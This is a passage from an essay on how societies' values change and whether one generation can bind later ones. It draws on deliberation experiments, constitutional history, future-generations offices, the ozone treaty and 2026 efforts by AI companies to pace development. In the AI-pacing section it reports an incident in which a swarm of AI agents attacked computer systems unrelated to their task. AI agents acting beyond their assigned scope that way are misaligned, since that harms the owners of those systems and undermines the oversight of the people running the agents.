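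Generational replacement is too slow to explain the fastest changes, though. Figueroa and Fouka note that the share of Americans who approved of same-sex relations rose from 20% to 60% between 1990 and 2020. At the same rate of replacement, about half the adults of 2020 would have been adults in 1990. If that half had stayed at 20%, overall approval could have reached 60% only if every new adult approved, so many older people must have changed their minds. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that lasting change was somewhat more common on high-profile issues, as well as among the young.

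Researchers still disagree about how settled adults' values are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence that values change after major life transitions, which short panel studies can miss, and looks for such changes in six long-running panels. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have reached different conclusions because they ask whether people change instead of how much.

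If most lasting change happens in youth, correction by argument will usually take decades. People who choose what children read and hear will also have more influence than people who win debates among adults. The slow pace is a serious weakness if AI or competition can push values in a new direction within a few years.

### What a weekend of argument does

Deliberation experiments test whether adults change their minds when they have good information and time to talk. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. They read balanced briefings on 47 policy proposals, discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 voters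 did not attend but answered the same survey as those who did.

Many participants changed their opinions a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The share of Republicans who wanted to keep DACA, a programme that protects people who came to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The control group hardly changed. Some opinion moved away from the middle, as Democratic opposition to the refugee cut rose from 58% to 75%. But on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals, the two parties' average positions moved closer together.

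Most of this didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. Participants' policy views had moved a long way back, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear in comparison with the control group. According to PolicyEd, their feelings about the other party had mostly reverted too. At a later event in the same series, on election reform, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend but had fallen back to 38% three months later.

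Interest in politics lasted better than the changes in policy views. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group did, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Just before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points in participants' voting intentions and by 3.8 points in the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening" and show that differences in who dropped out don't explain it. It is still odd that voting intentions differed so much after policy views had largely returned to where they started, and researchers should repeat the experiment before relying much on this result.

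Fading does less harm if people make a decision while the arguments are fresh, as Fishkin and colleagues point out. A law can also outlast the mood that produced it. But a long reflection depends on later people continuing to accept its conclusions, and one weekend of deliberation is a poor model for that. British abolitionists kept up their campaign for nearly 50 years, so people who forgot the arguments would soon hear them again. These experiments also measured views on policy, and someone who changes their mind about refugees after learning more facts may have the same values as before.

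### Help from AI

Weekend-long deliberations with expert panels reach few people, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes an experiment in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy online in 104 small groups. An automated moderator managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and stepped in when someone was uncivil. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Majorities of Republicans came to support serious action on greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear plants. Participants rated the automated moderator at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human ones.

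Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", from a 2024 study, also writes statements for a group, using one language model to draft statements that members might all accept and another to predict how strongly each member would endorse them. Members then criticise the draft, and the system revises it. DeepMind tested this on 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that groups were also less divided afterwards, though the revised statements tended to give minorities more weight than their share of the group.

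A 56% preference is a modest lead, and people can approve a statement without changing their values, especially if its wording is vague. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. A reflection that relied on AI might therefore lose the people most likely to object to it.

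AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on such systems and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save a lot of time. But if only the representative is exposed to the arguments, the person it represents has no new reason to accept the conclusion.

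The quality of AI's judgement matters too. AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics, where a computer can check every step, but moral questions rarely allow such a check. Deciding which research is worth doing is a closer comparison, since experts often disagree about it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model matched the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, so the order of the models means little. But there was no sign that models' judgement of research had improved along with their mathematics.

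*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested this on a larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, and the study compared them with what people published in 2026. The proposals had similar tasks and methods to the published work but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI found that the AI proposals fell short most in their chances of success and least in presentation.

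That combination is worrying for moral debate, because a listener notices presentation first and may never find out whether the advice was good. These tests concern research, not ethics, and models may improve. But even a model that matched the experts would inherit their mistakes, and Aristotle, an expert in his day, defended slavery. For now, AI seems most useful for the parts of a moral argument that people can check, such as the facts, the logic, and whether an important objection is missing.

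### How to find out

Strimling's team has published predictions of how opinion will change on particular issues, so people can check them within 20 years. The most informative cases would be those where arguments about harm conflict with strong economic interests, as with factory farming. If voters in several countries banned it while meat from other sources was still much more expensive, that would be strong evidence that arguments can overcome interests. If they banned it only after a cheap substitute became available, the result would look more like Williams's account of slavery.

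An experiment on deliberation would have to last much longer than a weekend. Researchers could randomly assign some schools and towns to hold discussions every year for ten years, give others the same facts without discussion, and give the rest neither. Humans would lead some of the discussions and AIs the others. The researchers would ask participants in all three groups to judge detailed moral cases as well as policies, and follow everyone for another ten years.

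The organisers could also give some groups good arguments and others bad arguments that were equally well presented, and explain the deception afterwards. If both changed people's values by the same amount, there would be little reason to trust a long reflection, however many people it persuaded. If the good arguments changed values more but the effect lasted only among teenagers, argument could still change a society's values, though only as fast as one generation replaced another.

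## Whether one generation can bind later ones

If values change mainly as one generation replaces another, people who have won a moral argument may want to protect its conclusion from successors who never heard the argument. They can write the conclusion into a constitution or treaty, or set up an office to represent people not yet born. A long reflection would need protections like these to last, but the same methods could preserve a mistake.

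### Ulysses and the young Russian

The usual example of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. This is easy to justify because before the song he wants to live, afterwards he is glad to be alive, and he overrules himself only for the short time in between.

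Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the 19th century expects to inherit large estates and, as a socialist, wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

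Suppose that at 50 he asks her to revoke it. He may have grown selfish, or he may have learned that the plots would be too small to feed anyone, but her promise requires her to refuse in either case. Unlike Ulysses, who was glad to have been bound once his ship had passed the Sirens, he may never be glad of the binding again. Moral drift is usually more like his case than Ulysses's, since new values can last and there may be no later moment when everyone agrees that the old ones were right.

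In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster compared a society adopting a constitution to a person binding himself. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. A majority often writes a constitution to restrain its opponents, and even a unanimous convention mostly binds people who took no part in it.

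The US Constitution of 1787, for example, barred Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and barred any amendment that would have changed this sooner. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on protecting the trade from other people's moral objections. Traders brought tens of thousands more Africans into the country before the protection expired.

### Jefferson and Madison

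Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not ruin it. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after that time, and that enforcing one for longer would be an act of force. With today's longer lives, the same calculation would give more than 30 years.

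Jefferson expected the reply that the living can always repeal what they dislike. He answered that repeal takes much more effort than letting a law lapse. Factions can block repeal, private interests can bribe legislators, and assemblies may represent people unfairly, so a law can remain in force long after most people have stopped wanting it.

Madison wrote back in February 1790 with several objections. A government that expired on a fixed date might leave a period with no government, and would lose the respect people give to old institutions. Property owners would not know whether their rights would survive the next expiry. He also argued that some debts, such as those from the War of Independence, benefit later generations, so it is fair to ask those generations to help pay.

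Madison's deepest objection was that people come of age every day, not one generation at a time. If laws bind only those who have agreed to them, each newcomer would have to approve every law, including the rule that the majority decides. He thought people could instead consent tacitly, by leaving in place laws they were free to change.

Madison was right about the practical problems with Jefferson's plan, and no country has adopted it. But leaving a law in place shows tacit consent only if people are able to repeal it, and Jefferson worried that they might not be. Under a constitution that AI enforced, they might not be able to repeal anything.

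In a milder form of Jefferson's idea, 14 American states must ask voters every 10 or 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. None of these votes has led to a convention since Rhode Island held one in 1986. Voters may be content, or they may be afraid of what a convention might do.

### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated that half fail by about age 18, close to Jefferson's figure, and that only 19% reach 50. About 7% fail before age two. Western European constitutions have lasted 32 years on average, and Latin American ones about 12.

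If half of all constitutions fail within 18 years, the average risk of failure is about 3.8% a year. At a constant 3.8%, 15% of constitutions would last 50 years. The actual figure is 19%, so constitutions seem to become only slightly safer with age. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a constitution would need an annual risk of about 0.07%, roughly 55 times lower than 3.8%.

Wars, coups and other crises end many constitutions, but Elkins and colleagues found that design also matters. Constitutions last longer if more groups take part in making and enforcing them, if they are more detailed, and if they are easier to amend. Although constitutions are meant to be hard to change, people who can't amend one when circumstances change have more reason to abandon it. Donald Lutz's earlier work on American state constitutions suggested that those amended at a moderate rate last longest.

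Easy amendment may not be what makes constitutions last longer, since stable countries may be more willing to adopt flexible rules. Ginsburg and Melton argued in 2015 that a country's habits of amendment are a better predictor of how often it amends its constitution than its formal rules are. A country that copied another's amendment rule might therefore not get the same result.

A constitution can also survive while the values in it change completely. The US Constitution protected slavery until 1865 and has banned it since, yet Elkins and colleagues count it as one constitution. Its survival is good evidence that a framework for settling disputes can last for more than two centuries, but much weaker evidence that any particular value can.

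### Offices for people not yet born

Some countries have tried to protect later generations by giving them an official advocate.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to lead it. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills, and in practice he could delay legislation by asking for time to prepare an opinion. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't appoint a successor, and it abolished the commission in 2010. Members had complained about its cost and about how much an unelected official could interfere with their work.

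In 2007, Hungary's parliament set up an independent ombudsman for future generations, who investigated complaints, mostly about the environment, and could intervene in court cases. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution that merged the separate ombudsmen into one office from 2012. The advocate for future generations became a deputy with less independence. The government defended this as a simplification, but around the same time it also weakened many other independent checks. The new constitution mentions duties to future generations, but their advocate lost much of the power to enforce them.

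Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act, passed in 2015, requires public bodies to set long-term goals and show how they are pursuing them. A commissioner advises them, reviews their work and makes recommendations, but can't block their decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had criticised. The First Minister also cited its cost, so it is hard to tell how much difference the commissioner made.

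The Welsh office has outlasted the Israeli one and kept its independence for longer than the Hungarian one did, perhaps because its weaker powers provoke less opposition. The Israeli commissioner's ability to delay bills made the office useful but also gave legislators a reason to get rid of it. The Welsh law had other advantages, since it followed a long public consultation and spread its duties across many bodies. With only three cases, nobody can say which of these mattered most. But all three offices have depended on living politicians, because people who don't exist yet can't vote to keep them.

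### A game between generations

Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues (2014) directly tested whether people care about their successors in *Cooperating with the future*. In their "intergenerational goods game", five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20 and exchange them for money. If the group takes 50 or less in total, the pool refills for another group of five. If it takes more, the pool is gone and later groups get nothing. Players gain nothing by leaving half the pool.

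When everyone chose alone, the groups almost always exhausted the pool within a few generations. Most players took no more than their sustainable share of 10, but a minority took much more. If four players take 10 and one takes 20, the total is 60, which exceeds the sustainable total of 50, so a single greedy player can deprive everyone who comes later.

In another version, the players voted on how much to take, and everyone had to take the median amount. Groups then sustained the pool consistently. According to the researchers, this worked because the generous majority could restrain the greedy minority, and because players who would hold back only if others did no longer had to worry that their restraint would be wasted. Voting did not save the pool when it bound only some players.

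A vote protects the pool much better when it binds everyone. Suppose each player has a 30% chance of wanting 20 and otherwise wants 10. With free choice, the pool survives a generation only if all five want 10 (a 17% chance). With a median vote, it survives if at least three want 10 (an 84% chance). If the vote binds three players and leaves two free, the chance falls to 38%. Even at 84% per generation, the pool would have only about a 17% chance of lasting ten generations, so the real groups probably did better in large part because voting reassured the players.

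This experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't show that one generation can bind the next. The players bound only their own group, and every later group voted again. The experiment therefore supports rules that each generation renews.

The game played by the chain of strangers also left out most of what makes the real problem hard. Everyone wanted money, so no later group could decide that the pool wasn't worth saving. The players knew exactly how much they could take, nobody campaigned or lobbied, and a computer enforced the vote perfectly. No rival group could get rich by emptying its own pool and then attack the others.

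### The ozone layer and human cloning

Nations have rivals, and no computer enforces their votes, but they have sometimes jointly restrained themselves. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined, and together they have ended about 99% of their use of the main chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol addressed countries' fear of losing out to others if they gave up ozone-depleting chemicals. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country couldn't profit by refusing to join. Rich members paid for poorer ones to switch and gave them extra time. Large violations also show up in atmospheric measurements. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2013. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

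It also helped that the sacrifice was small. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone, because the cuts would prevent so many skin cancers. Companies also soon found substitutes.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to cut the main ozone-depleting chemicals by half. Its members review the science regularly, and a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without every parliament having to ratify the change. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. Governments bound themselves to a process of revision at least as much as to a fixed limit.

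Restraint on human cloning and on editing embryos that will become children has worked with much weaker agreements. The 2005 United Nations declaration on cloning isn't binding. Most countries that regulate such editing forbid it, but each made its own rules. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, a court in China sent him to prison.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses cases like this to argue that restraint over valuable technologies is common and doesn't require a world government. She points out that countries have barely pursued genetic changes to humans, though doing so might make them more competitive. She suspects that economic forces are weaker than people think, and notes that Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

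This is a useful correction to the idea that anything profitable will happen. But a country that edited embryos would wait 20 years for the resulting adults, and parents could refuse to take part. Its rivals would have plenty of time to respond and so little reason to rush. A company that trains a better AI model, by contrast, can sell it within months and use it to build the next one. Its rivals might also struggle to tell what it was doing inside its data centres.

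Many pauses have been short, but others have lasted much longer than planned, and a halt that a government announces as temporary may become permanent. Biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, and soon resumed. Germany suspended its oldest nuclear plants for three months in 2011 and then decided to close all its nuclear plants.

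### The attempt to slow AI

AI companies are a current test of whether rivals can restrain themselves. Their plans cover months rather than centuries, but they face the same problem of holding back when others may not.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports their reasoning that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories disagreed about what to do. One from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis.

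Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI's ability to build its successors could grow faster than people's ability to control it. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so. He also proposed, without further commitments from Anthropic, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

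The other three of the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace the same day, all within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to offer customers less than competition would, so Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that the work didn't need to wait for a waiver, as AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports.

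Subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that they object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They cite the employees' July statement as early evidence of coordination. On this view, a company may legally slow down alone and lose ground to its rivals, but it may not make an agreement with them that would prevent that loss. The plaintiffs still have a point, because companies that wanted to avoid competing could use a promise to slow down for safety as cover. They say that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules, which would at least make the decision public.

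President Trump had rejected calls for regulation, but on 29 September he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, bring in outside assessors and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), but nobody can enforce it in court.

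None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may advance. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the most important part may be a promise to meet regularly and set standards, because this might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. Under a timetable that officials and the companies set on 3 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and aims to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

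Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a law that would make only the leading developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, contrasts with the longer one it wants for everyone. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

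Also on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. OpenAI had paused training in September at "a real competitive cost", and didn't know whether its rivals were following comparable standards. Conditional cooperators in the laboratory game had the same worry. Outside evaluators could ease that worry if they could compare companies and publish the results.

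An advantage of a fixed waiting period is that it slows fast progress more than slow progress. If each new model takes 12 months and the wait adds three, a company produces 0.8 models a year instead of one. If AI cuts the work to one month, the same wait reduces the rate from 12 models a year to three. A 14-day wait would reduce it only to about eight. The real effect would be smaller if companies could use older models in the meantime.

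Critics think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that by racing to the frontier to set an example, Anthropic pushes others to race too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* concludes that commercial rivals seldom hold back, contrasting the scientists at Asilomar with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

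So far the companies have mostly avoided binding themselves as Ulysses did, because each can drop its own limits. Amodei's law would bind Anthropic, but it would also bind Anthropic's rivals, as Elster would expect. It could still be a good law, because only a rule that covers every leading company would let a cautious one slow down without falling behind. A company in the lead might also want such a rule for selfish reasons.

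Even such a law would not cover other countries. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. Burnham admits that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that he will need both the United States and China on board. AI has none of the features that made the ozone treaty easy, such as cheap substitutes and violations that anyone can measure from the air. But the companies went from a staff petition to dated commitments in only five months, which few people would have predicted.

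### Fixing a value or protecting revision

A speed limit on AI gives people time to change course without settling what anyone should value. Other bindings try to stop later voters from changing a particular value, and the two kinds have different weaknesses.

Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. This clause has survived for 77 years, but most Germans have agreed with it for nearly all that time, so it has never had to stop a determined majority. The constitution also allows the German people to replace it altogether.

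A constitutional rule meant to be permanent can fail when powerful people stop agreeing to it, as happened in Honduras. The country's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade anyone to amend the limit. The wording was as firm as Germany's, but the Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term in 2017.

The same device can also protect something terrible. In March 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Its supporters hoped to prevent a war. Had they succeeded, later abolitionists would have had almost no legal way to end slavery nationwide.

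Bindings that protect revision are safer in this respect, but people can misuse them too. Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, come closest to Jefferson's plan. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the US government, and the party that passed it set it to expire the day before the next presidential term began. The expiry date kept the law from restricting free speech permanently, but it also ensured that the party's opponents couldn't use the law against it if they won.

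Legislatures can get into the habit of renewing laws that are due to expire. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then kept extending them. Since 2015 it has also blocked clinical trials that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo, through a clause in the annual spending law that lapses unless Congress passes it again. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, but the full committee restored it. A ban that must be renewed every year can therefore last for many years if enough people still want it.

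Waiting periods work best against temporary passions. In Sweden, parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Suppose a rash proposal has a 10% chance of passing each vote and a sound one has a 90% chance, and the two votes are independent. The second vote cuts the rash proposal's chance to 1% but leaves the sound one with 81%. A waiting period would have helped Ulysses, whose temptation soon passed, but it would do little for the young Russian, because a generation that has lost its ideals will probably still lack them after the next election.

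A supermajority requirement protects whatever is already in place, good or bad. Thirteen states can block an amendment to the US Constitution, and the 13 smallest hold less than 5% of the population. A supermajority can also be easier to win than it looks. In 2010, Hungary's electoral system gave Orbán's party two-thirds of the seats for about 53% of the vote. The party then wrote a constitution that requires later parliaments to have a two-thirds majority to change the laws on many other subjects.

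On the evidence so far, commitments that bind later generations seem to last longer when people can change their content without destroying the framework. The constitutional data and the ozone treaty both support this. A rule that fixes one value can also last, but mostly where later people still share the value, in which case the rule itself contributes little. Such a rule is most clearly useful for protecting people during a short lapse, when a majority is frightened or angry and would regret the result. Nobody has found a legal text that can prevent a lasting change in values among the people who have to enforce it.

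### Evidence that would help

Researchers could get better evidence on whether regular chances to revise make a constitution stronger by comparing American states that must ask voters about a convention every 10 or 20 years with similar states that don't. They could see which group more often removed provisions that most residents had come to reject. If the states with automatic votes did no better, Jefferson's distinction between expiry and repeal would matter less than he thought.

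Researchers could use the intergenerational game to test inherited limits more directly. The first group would set a limit for all later groups. Depending on the chain, those groups could overturn it by a simple majority, by four votes out of five, or not at all. In half of the chains, the amount the pool could sustain would change after a few generations, making the old limit harmful. The best rule would be the one that most often kept good limits and removed bad ones. If later groups threw out good limits as readily as bad ones, that would strengthen the case for binding successors more tightly.

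For AI, the first useful results will come from the deadlines in December and January. Meeting them would show only that companies can keep promises that require little sacrifice. A much better test will come when a company has delayed a model and a rival releases a stronger one. If the company keeps to its delay, and outside evaluators can confirm this, voluntary restraint will look more promising than the history of commercial rivalry suggests. If companies drop their limits at that point but obey a legal waiting period once a government imposes one, the result will resemble that of the laboratory game, in which restraint held only when it bound everyone.
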